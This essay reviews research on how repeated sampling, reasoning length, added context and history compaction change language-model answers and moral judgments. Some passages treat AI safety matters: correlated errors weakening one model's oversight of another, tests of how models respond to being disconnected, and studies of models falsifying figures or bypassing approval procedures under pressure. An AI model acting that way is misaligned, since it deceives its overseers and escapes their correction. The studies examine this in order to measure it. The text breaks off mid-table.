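This works only if the verifier favours B over A. If it is as likely as the model to accept A's usual argument, more runs only produce more accepted copies of A. That is a concern when the verifier is another language model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that larger models make more closely correlated errors, even when different companies built them, and that this undermines one model's checks on another.

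### What does success at large k show?

With repeated sampling and verification, average scores often follow

$$\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^{b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative constants fitted to the data. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take this law from earlier experiments. Since $k^b$ shrinks towards zero, pass@k approaches 1.

On a single question, the failure rate $(1-p)^k$ falls much faster than this law implies. Fogelson and colleagues cite Schaeffer and others, who attribute the slow curve to averaging over questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a test with probability 0.35 per run and the other half with probability 0.001. Its average pass@k is 50% at ten runs, 55% at 100 and 82% at 1,000. After the first ten runs, nearly all the improvement comes from the hard half.

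We can infer very little about the model from the limit of 1. A language model gives every token some probability, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, any answer that fits within the budget will eventually turn up. On a test with four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that two models of very different ability will converge on any score with an upper bound, and pass@k is such a score. They note that the difference may persist if one instead counts the orders of magnitude by which each model has reduced its failure rate.

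This complicates the question of whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, lets the model solve new problems or only makes it find its existing solutions more often. Training can certainly make it find existing solutions more often. Hägele and colleagues describe work by Huang and others that treats self-improvement as "sharpening", in which training concentrates probability on high-quality responses.

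Sharpening can raise a model's accuracy on a single run while reducing the number of questions it solves at least once in many runs. Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of answering each of ten questions correctly, and training raises this to 0.9 on six of them but lowers it to 0.001 on the other four. Average accuracy on one run rises from 10% to 54%, but pass@100, the expected share of questions solved at least once in 100 runs, falls from almost 100% to 64%.

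Such a crossing would be evidence that training had narrowed the model's range, but the untrained model's successes at large $k$ might be lucky guesses, so the experimenter should check the reasoning as well as the answers. The comparison also depends on $k$. If training raises the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, the solution becomes much easier to find in a few runs, but training adds nothing at unlimited $k$ because the untrained model would eventually find it too. Any claim about whether training widens a model's reach therefore has to specify the number of runs.

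### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repetition removes some errors and preserves others. Hägele and colleagues measured the two kinds separately by splitting error into bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is the spread of single answers around that average. In one version of their measure, $y$ is a list with a 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, $f$ is one run's answer in the same form, and $\bar f$ is the average over runs. Then

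$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, with each first summed over all the questions. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means its errors are almost all inconsistent.

For the question with answers A, B and C, $\bar f$ is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the squared bias is 0.645 and the variance is 0.655. The error is 1.300, and incoherence is 0.50.

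Averaging the answers of $E$ runs divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers per GPQA question from OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging up to 32 at a time. In the example, averaging ten runs cuts the error to 0.71 and incoherence to 9%. But the average is a list of probabilities, with A ahead of B. If someone needs a single answer and takes the majority vote, the result settles on A, the wrong answer, as the number of runs grows. In that limit the variance is 0 but the squared bias is 2, so the error rises from 1.3 to 2.

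### Do answers scatter more when reasoning is longer?

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt. Their main multiple-choice results use a version of the split based on log probabilities, but the version above gave similar results.

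They compared longer and shorter reasoning in three ways, which can easily be confused.

| Comparison | Accuracy with longer reasoning | Incoherence with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model reasons for longer on average | Lower | Higher |
| Longer and shorter runs on the same question | About the same | Higher |
| A larger budget imposed on the same questions | Higher | Slightly lower, except for Sonnet 4 |

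The first comparison mixes length with difficulty. The second avoids this by splitting each question's runs at their median length, but it still doesn't show that extra reasoning makes the answers vary more, since a run may become long because the model has trouble choosing. The experimenters changed the reasoning budget only in the third comparison, and there incoherence mostly fell. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the model more chance to backtrack and correct itself, but the companies don't publish how their effort settings work.

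*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the second comparison. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, but a long one can do so for almost any option. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This is a good objection to treating the result as a fact about how models fail. The correlation is still useful for judging how far to trust a single run, because an unusually long run suggests that other runs may disagree.

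More scattered errors can also be easier to correct. Suppose the short runs on a question give A with probability 0.6 and B, the right answer, with probability 0.4. The long runs also give B with probability 0.4, but give A, C and D with probability 0.2 each. Accuracy is the same, and incoherence rises from 40% to 60%. But a vote now picks the right answer, B, where a vote over the short runs would pick A.

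### Does a single long run settle?

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose a simple mathematical model of one run. The reasoning consists of steps that each pose a smaller question, answer it and adjust a running belief. If $e_k$ is the error in that belief after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma\varepsilon_k,$$

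where $\gamma$ is the size of the adjustment, $\alpha_k$ is how well the smaller question addresses the remaining error, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise in its answer. Jin and colleagues allow $\gamma$ to change from step to step. They conclude that the expected squared error first falls, as bias shrinks, and then rises, as variance accumulates, so that there is one best length.

The rise doesn't follow if the steps stay equally good. With $\gamma$ fixed, and with $\alpha_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ drawn independently from the same distributions at every step, the expected squared error $E_k$ obeys

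$$E_k = \rho E_{k-1} + c$$

for constants $\rho$ and $c$. If $\rho$ is below 1, $E_k$ moves steadily towards $c/(1-\rho)$ and never turns back. For error to fall and then rise, later steps must be noisier, larger or less well aimed than earlier ones. That may happen in practice, but it has to be shown separately.

Under these constant conditions, an endless run never settles. If the smaller questions are well aimed on average, its bias disappears, but each new step adds noise that keeps the belief moving around the right answer. Averaging many such runs would remove this noise, which running longer does not. Real runs seem more stable, since Scalena and colleagues found that the answer almost never changes after the commitment boundary. But two runs can still settle on different answers, and only repetition reveals the disagreement.

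### Larger models and the dispute over "incoherence"

The results for model size are much less clear than those for length. Hägele and colleagues found that as Qwen3 models got larger, incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though they call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They write in their abstract that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings".

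RobertM disputes this emphasis in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and notes that Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that two of the three settings in its main comparison show a clear positive relation between model size and incoherence. He accepts that the overall picture is complex and claims only that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence. He calls the result for length "extremely robust".

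Neither of those two positive settings measures disagreement between repeated attempts by a language model. One is a survey in which some people ranked animals, famous humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. In the other, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They always took the most probable token, so the variance is between runs from different starting points. Only the mixed results on MMLU and GPQA bear on whether repeated attempts agree.

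RobertM also complains that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost wholly incoherent, though it hardly makes any errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken model, but he thinks the low-error model would be reassuring, because if it pursued a wrong goal, it would not pursue the same one in every run. A commenter from the paper's side conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

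The ratio can also mislead about how well one run predicts another. Suppose a larger model cuts the squared bias from 0.5 to 0.1 and the variance from 0.5 to 0.2. Incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, even though the larger model's runs agree with one another more than the smaller model's do. The variance itself is a better measure of how well one run predicts the next.

### Does voting select more faithful reasoning?

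A majority vote across runs might filter out those whose stated reasoning had no effect on the answer, or it might favour them if a model's immediate guesses are especially consistent. Mehta tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with 1, 5 and 20 runs per problem, and counted a run as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told to write only the final number.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 runs | Share of runs counted as faithful |
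|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. But each run is independent and includes no information about how many others there will be, so requesting five runs cannot make Claude overthink more in any of them.

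The faithfulness score is also an average over single runs, so its expected value should be the same whether the experimenter takes 1, 5 or 20 runs. If Claude's immediate answer to the A, B and C question were A, 60% of its runs would count as faithful on average, however many were taken. The rise from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large to be chance, which suggests that something else changed between the conditions or that the software misread some answers. Other scores also look doubtful. A score of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, and 78% is low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a test where the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 90% in Verma's experiments.

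Even without these problems, the score would be a weak measure of faithfulness. It counts a model as unfaithful if it gets a sum right both with and without written working, but would count the same model as faithful if it made a mistake in the working.

The accuracy results are more informative, although only GPT-5.2's gain at five runs was statistically significant. One such result among eight comparisons could easily be chance. With 20 runs, the vote corrected 18 of GPT-5.2's single-run answers and replaced 10 right answers with wrong ones. For Claude, it corrected 14 and made 18 wrong. If the answers were extracted properly, the vote and the single run differed in correctness on roughly three problems in ten for both models, much more than the changes in accuracy suggest. One of Mehta's examples asks what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. The single run gave the right answer,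 $10, but five runs gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so 12 won the vote. A three-to-two split is very weak evidence about which answer would win with unlimited runs.

A test of whether voting favours faithful reasoning would have to compare runs within the same set of twenty and check whether those that agree with the majority depend more on their written steps than the others do.

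## What changes when the model has more context?

"More context" may mean a larger context window, more relevant information, or a longer history of the model's own work. The runs in a majority vote all start from the same prompt, but changing the prompt can alter a model's answers as much as changing its reasoning budget.

Suppose a customer sends a model twelve months of itemised bills and asks which of two phone plans will be cheaper for her over the next year. If the bills don't all fit in the context window, the software drops the oldest four months and the model works from the other eight. A larger window lets it read all twelve. She asks the same question and sends the same bills in both cases, so if the answer changes, the small window was a resource limit.

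Now suppose all the bills fit in the model's context and it answers A, but the customer then adds that she will be working abroad from January. Plan B may be the right answer given this new information, although A was right for what she first sent. If the model switches to B, it is answering a different question, so the switch is not evidence about its budget.

A longer history adds no facts about the customer. If the model writes down a wrong total for March and builds on it, the error comes from its own earlier text.

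If we write $x$ for the material supplied to the model, the answer distribution becomes $p(a \mid q, x, b)$. The budget gap compares two values of $b$ with $x$ fixed. To interpret the effect of changing $x$, we have to ask whether a perfect reasoner would also have changed its answer.

### Adding irrelevant text

A perfect reasoner would ignore irrelevant text, so experimenters can add such text to a prompt to test the effect of length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts of each problem first, then a long stretch of unrelated essays, then the question. They checked whether the models could recite the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. They report drops of 13.9% to 85% across models and tasks.

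Some commercial models hardly changed when the filler was blank. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini still added up variables perfectly, and Gemini's score on GSM8K rose by 6.2 points. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its published scores on two other tasks are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error somewhere in its results.

In Du and colleagues' most striking result, accuracy fell even when the filler was masked so that the model could not attend to it. They concluded that length does harm by itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces the fall but disputes the conclusion. In a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the words the model can read, a kind of gap that does not occur in training.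 I find this objection convincing about masking, but visible filler can still do harm. Blank space lowered a small Qwen model's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

Newer reasoning models also lose accuracy, apparently in part because they reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

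| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. They used less of their budget even though the operator had not reduced it, so an experiment on context can accidentally create a budget gap. When prompted for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more in both conditions, but its reasoning was still 51% shorter after the Shakespeare text.

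Shorter reasoning doesn't always make a model much less accurate. The largest reduction in length, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA-Diamond questions as the second turn of a conversation about unrelated problems, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Most of the omitted text seems to be checking. When MATH-500 problems followed Shakespeare text, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12.4% shorter before the first candidate answer and 36.1% shorter after it. On easy problems, the text after the first candidate answer is often redundant.

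### LEAPS: long inputs that matter

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on long inputs of relevant text. Six of the twelve tasks require state tracking, in which the model reads a list of changes and works out the final state. One is the cup puzzle, now with 100 tables of five cups and three balls. The others involve piles of coins, market orders, machine-learning experiments and edits to real code. The remaining six require pattern learning, such as inferring a rock-paper-scissors player's strategy, predicting a chess player's next move, or forecasting events from earlier cases.

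Longer inputs should make pattern learning easier, because the extra observations provide new information. Extra swaps in the cup puzzle add work, but the model still only has to keep track of where the balls are.

Yen and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. At that length, the models were nearly perfect at finding facts in a text, but often did no better than simple guessing strategies on tasks involving cups, coins and market orders. Scores on LEAPS tasks fell by as much as 80% as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some models initially improved at pattern learning, but most failed to use the extra observations.

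A longer list of swaps is a different puzzle, so these curves don't measure a budget gap. Yen and colleagues came closer to measuring one by keeping the inputs at 64,000 or 128,000 tokens and letting reasoning models generate 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Scores on some tasks rose up to 16,000 generated tokens and then levelled off. Chess scores were lower with the longer input, and Yen and colleagues conclude that more thinking is not enough.

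That conclusion covers two different failures. On a cup puzzle, a Qwen 3.5 model copied out the swaps one by one and had reached swap 817 when its budget ran out. On a market-forecasting question, the answer in two examples equalled the last number in the data, and GPT-OSS-120B treated this as the rule and finished with a wrong answer. If a model finishes a share $f$ of its runs and gets a share $s$ of those right, its score is $fs$. A model that finishes 40% of its runs and gets 75% of them right scores 30%, the same as a model that always finishes and is right 30% of the time. Only the first model has unfinished runs that a larger budget could complete, though these may be on harder questions.

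For the cup puzzle, 32,000 tokens may have been too few. Copying out a list that fills 128,000 tokens takes about 128,000 more. Some models also can't fit 128,000 tokens of input and a long answer into their context windows, so those models couldn't use part of the extra budget. But the question concerned only one of the 100 tables, and writing down only that table's swaps would take about a hundredth of the tokens. The Qwen model therefore failed partly because it used a wasteful method.

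### Instructions spread over several turns

In ordinary conversations, people often supply information piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulates this by splitting 600 instructions into fragments. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and another model, playing the user, reveals at most one more detail per turn.

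"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. Performance fell by 39% on average when the models received the instructions in fragments, one at a time over several turns. When they received the same fragments as a single list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The reasoning models o3 and R1 did about as badly as the rest.

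Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A single conversation is therefore a poor guide to what the model would answer in another conversation with the same facts.

An early wrong answer isn't evidence of a budget gap, since the model didn't yet have all the facts. A variant in which a final message restates all the facts is more informative. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6% with the restatement, 59.1% without it, and 90.9% when it received all the facts in a list at the start. GPT-4o therefore did 14 points worse with the same facts when the conversation also contained its own earlier attempts. Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem to models answering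 too early and then relying on their own wrong assumptions.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the lost performance to models misreading what the user wants. The simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumption, though a real person might. Rewriting their messages to make the intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. The two explanations are compatible, because a misreading does more damage if the model keeps building on it.

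A model's own errors can also do harm when the instructions are clear. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which earlier mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely. Gemma 3 12B worked correctly for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, but this helps only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the task as looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and notes that self-conditioning disappeared when models could think before each step. A model can recompute a sum more easily than it can detect that it misinterpreted the user, so this finding need not conflict with the poor results of o3 and R1.

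### Replacing the history with a summary

An agent, meaning a model that works on a task over many steps with tools, can fill its window before it finishes. Many systems then use context compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses, a language model summarises the work so far, and the agent resumes with the summary in place of the original text. If $z_t$ is the context at step $t$, $B$ the limit on its length and $C$ the summariser, the rule in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) is

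$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le B,\\ C(\bar z_{t+1}; B) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z_{t+1}$ is the old context plus the latest action and its result. After a compaction, the agent has no other record of its past. Some systems soften this by keeping the last few turns word for word, as in *CompactionRL* (2026).

*RECAP* (2026) points out that losses can accumulate because each new summary also summarises the previous one. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. Timing also matters. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary made at a fixed interval interrupted a web search and erased four facts the model had already verified, so it had to guess.

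Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how often an agent still succeeds after its history is compressed. They used 200 web-search, programming and office tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had left. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

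The true loss is probably smaller than the fall from 100%, because an agent that kept its full history might also sometimes fail under such a tight step limit. Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include such an agent. The compression was also severe. The programming histories averaged only 2,300 tokens at the first stopping point, which left about 230 for the summary.

The effect of stopping later depended on where the agent had stored its progress. On web searches, success fell from 52.9% at the first stopping point to 34.6% at the last, because the evidence was only in the history. On programming tasks, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the edited code remained. At the last stopping point, an agent with the edited code but no summary succeeded 71.9% of the time.

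Among failed runs, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary had omitted something critical. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, an error that appeared in 56.7% of the runs that failed early and 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. An agent working from such a summary may report its current reasons accurately and still overstate the evidence, because the summary replaced the text that contained the doubt.

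### Does the stated reasoning reflect the whole context?

Context can affect a model's reasoning without the written reasoning revealing the effect. Rodionov and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems that followed the Shakespeare extract and found only brief remarks that the extract was irrelevant. To test for an effect, they removed the last 64 tokens of the reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, but in only 21% with none. Since the preceding reasoning was identical, the extract must have made the model more likely to stop.

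A sentence telling the model to check everything again was also added, and the model then continued with or without the extract. Gemma 4 31B reached 68.3% accuracy with the extract and 71.8% without it. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68.5% and 69.3%, a difference of about three problems, which could be chance.

The same method can test the effect of a relevant passage. Let $x$ be the full context, $x'$ the context with the passage replaced by neutral text of similar length, and $r$ the reasoning written under $x$, cut off before it states an answer. The passage's direct effect is the total variation distance between $p(a \mid q, x, r)$ and $p(a \mid q, x', r)$. If this is zero, any effect the passage had on the answer came through the reasoning. The reasoning may still not mention the passage, as when Zaman and Srivastava moved reasoning written under a cue to a prompt without the cue.

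The experimenter should therefore also compare complete runs with $x$ and with $x'$, as in the hint test. If the answers don't change, the model probably didn't use the passage, and reasoning that leaves it out may accurately describe the part of the context it used. If the answers change, reasoning that doesn't mention the passage has left out an influence. Replacing one passage at a time can miss an influence when two passages contain the same fact, so the experimenter should also replace them together. For an agent that has compacted its history, the test has to use the summary as $x$, because the agent no longer has the original.

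## Do moral judgments survive longer reasoning?

Most of the tests so far had an answer key that showed whether a larger budget made an answer better or worse, but many moral questions have none. Suppose a model with a short budget says that a nurse may lie to a dying patient about his son's arrest, but with a long budget says that she may not. We can measure this budget gap, but we have to decide what the nurse should do before we can call it a positive or negative flip. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) points out that, for the same reason, we can't dismiss unstable moral judgments as noise around a true answer.

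An experimenter can still check whether judgments change more between reasoning budgets than between repeated runs at the same budget, whether they stay the same when the question is reworded, and whether the model acts on them. Agreement between models is another possible measure, but models trained on similar texts could make the same mistake.

### The same model with and without thinking

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing. Madur changed only the provider's reasoning setting, keeping each model's weights, the scenario and the prompt the same. Each model gave a yes-or-no moral judgment and chose a label for its ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Madur took three samples at each setting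 and compared the majority answers.

| Model | Change of setting | Average reasoning tokens | Judgments changed | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off to a cap of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | None to medium effort | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal to low | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off to on | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off to on | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

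Claude wrote only 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so we can learn almost nothing about long reasoning from its stability. Gemini still reasons a little at its minimal setting, so its two modes are more alike than their labels suggest. The two models that wrote the most also changed the most judgments, but GPT-5.5 changed six times as many judgments as Gemini while using a sixth as many tokens.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Within a single mode, a model's three samples differed in judgment on up to 7 scenarios and in framework on 4 to 22. A second set of instant answers would have shown how many changes to expect without any thinking. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict, but the rationale is one of six framework labels and already varies between samples, which would produce the same pattern.

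The main results show whether the models' judgments moved closer together, but they don't separate changes towards "permissible" from changes towards "impermissible". On the 21 scenarios where the models' instant judgments were not unanimous, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed without thinking, and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement improved on ten of these scenarios and worsened on four, but this difference would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made.

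Even this modest rise may not come from thinking. Madur selected the disputed scenarios using the instant answers, so some were included only because one model's majority answer happened to differ from the one it usually gives. Repeating the instant test would resolve some of these disagreements and create new ones among the unanimous scenarios. With thinking, 4 of the 79 unanimous scenarios did split. Across all scenarios, agreement was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it, on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

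Madur also varied details such as a person's nationality or age in ten groups of three scenarios. Thinking reduced the number of groups with inconsistent judgments from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. These reductions are encouraging, but they amount to only one or two groups per model.

### Changing the wording or the circumstances

Trolley problems appear in many textbooks, so a model may just recall the usual answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used less familiar material, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models without extended reasoning assigned blame to the poster, the other party, both or neither.

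Small edits to the posts, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Repetition alone would produce about as many changes, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when asked again. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

The study also ran a small test of the reasoning budget. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changed almost as many, 22.5%, even though it added no reasoning.

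Models built to reason at length were not much more stable. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on 1,200 texts, compared with roughly 22% to 28% for the ordinary models when the instructions were rearranged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also contrast the 19.4% with the 12.4% of verdicts that rewording changed in their full collection. That comparison is biased against the reasoning models because the 1,200 texts contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blame the other party, which is by far the most stable kind. The reasoning models also differ from the ordinary ones in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of deliberation.

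Models gave less stable verdicts when they rechecked their conclusions. When a model rechecked under all three arrangements of the instructions, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. This doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable, because the dilemma seems to prompt the rechecking. When one model rechecked on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time. Close cases would lead to both more rechecking and more disagreement, much as hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

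Other changes to a prompt add something that may matter morally. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) includes a dilemma in which the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader, and a variant in which the hostages are the agent's own family. Other variants spell out the good consequences of breaking a moral rule or describe the victims' suffering vividly. Across 22 models, such additions mostly made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Human volunteers also shifted, by 12 points when the person affected was someone close to them. A model that changes its judgment here isn't necessarily unstable, because a careful reasoner might think family ties matter.

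Sauter and Schirmer repeated the test on GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The average probability of breaking the rule moved by at most 2.5 points, except when the prompt spelled out the consequences to Qwen3-8B. In that case, reasoning made the model 5.4 points less likely to break the rule and reduced the effect of spelling out the consequences from 17.5 points to 11.6. Each model's overall leaning survived, but its individual judgments may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

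### Acting against one's own judgment

A model may also choose an action other than the one it judges to be right. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with a set of scenarios. In one, the job of a hospital administrator named Dana depends on reporting an average emergency-room wait below thirty minutes, but the true average is thirty-eight. In one call, the model says which option Dana should choose and why. In another, the model takes Dana's role and must reply with only the letter of an option.

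The model therefore judges after some reasoning but acts at once, so part of any difference between its judgment and its action comes from the difference in reasoning budget. To allow for this, each scenario has a matching version without the pressure, in which Dana's job is not at stake. On scenarios selected partly for the model's mixed behaviour, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct usually acted against its own judgment in 19% of the scenarios with pressure and 10% of the matching versions. The interval for the estimated effect of the pressure extends down to zero, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of the options, showed a clear effect of about 5 points. Of five models tested on the full set of scenarios, only OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed such an effect.

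Reblitz-Richardson then let these two models write up to 512 tokens about what was at stake before acting. The filler experiments showed that any text might change an answer, so in a control condition the models used the same budget to restate the situation without evaluating it. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning in only 8% of runs, so being cut off might also have affected its choice. A second control therefore cut off the restatement too.

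| Change in the probability of the violating option after moral reasoning | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a restatement | −7.7 points | −35.0 points |
| Compared with a restatement cut short | −11.2 points | −32.0 points |

Neither the length of the text nor the interruption explains the effect. Llama-3.1 finished its reasoning in 90% of runs and was tested on a different selection of scenarios, so the two columns don't show that reasoning helps it more.

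Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo-3 reason for up to 2,048 tokens on sixteen scenarios. In twelve of them, the model made the same decision as when it was forced to decide at 512 tokens. With so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. It is also unclear how often two 512-token runs would have agreed with each other. Three of the four changed decisions concerned harm to a third party, and they changed in both directions.

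Reasoning also reduced violations by about the same proportion when nothing was at stake. Under pressure, OLMo-3's probability of choosing the violating option after reasoning was 0.72 times its probability after a restatement, and without pressure the ratio was 0.73. For Llama-3.1, the ratios were 0.30 and 0.32. Reasoning seems to have made the models more likely to follow the norm in general, with no clear sign that it specifically counteracted the temptation.

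In these scenarios, the option that followed the norm was almost always the less harmful one, so Reblitz-Richardson had Claude and GPT write a further set. This set kept 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let someone absent suffer a loss that openly bypassing it would prevent. Reasoning made OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 less likely to bypass the procedure. OLMo-3 moved towards following it, and Llama-3.1 towards contacting the approver, which would not prevent the loss in time. GPT-OSS-20B bypassed the procedure in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and 25% with it. When the model was asked separately for its considered judgment, its answer matched the action it chose with reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases. Reasoning therefore usually improved the model's choices by its own standard, but often made them worse by the standard of Reblitz-Richardson, the only human reviewer,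 who chose to bypass the procedure in nine of ten scenarios.

### A settled view, a new view or a different norm?

Suppose a model playing Dana enters the false figure when it must answer at once, but the true one after reasoning. It may already have had a settled view against such lies that its quick answer did not express. It may have formed a view only while reasoning, from the considerations it wrote down. Or it may have applied whichever norm the prompt suggested as it reasoned, so that a prompt stressing Dana's loyalty to her colleagues would have led to the false entry. Rewording the prompt and repeating the test can help to distinguish these explanations.

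| What longer reasoning does | Two long runs on the same wording | Two long runs on different wordings |
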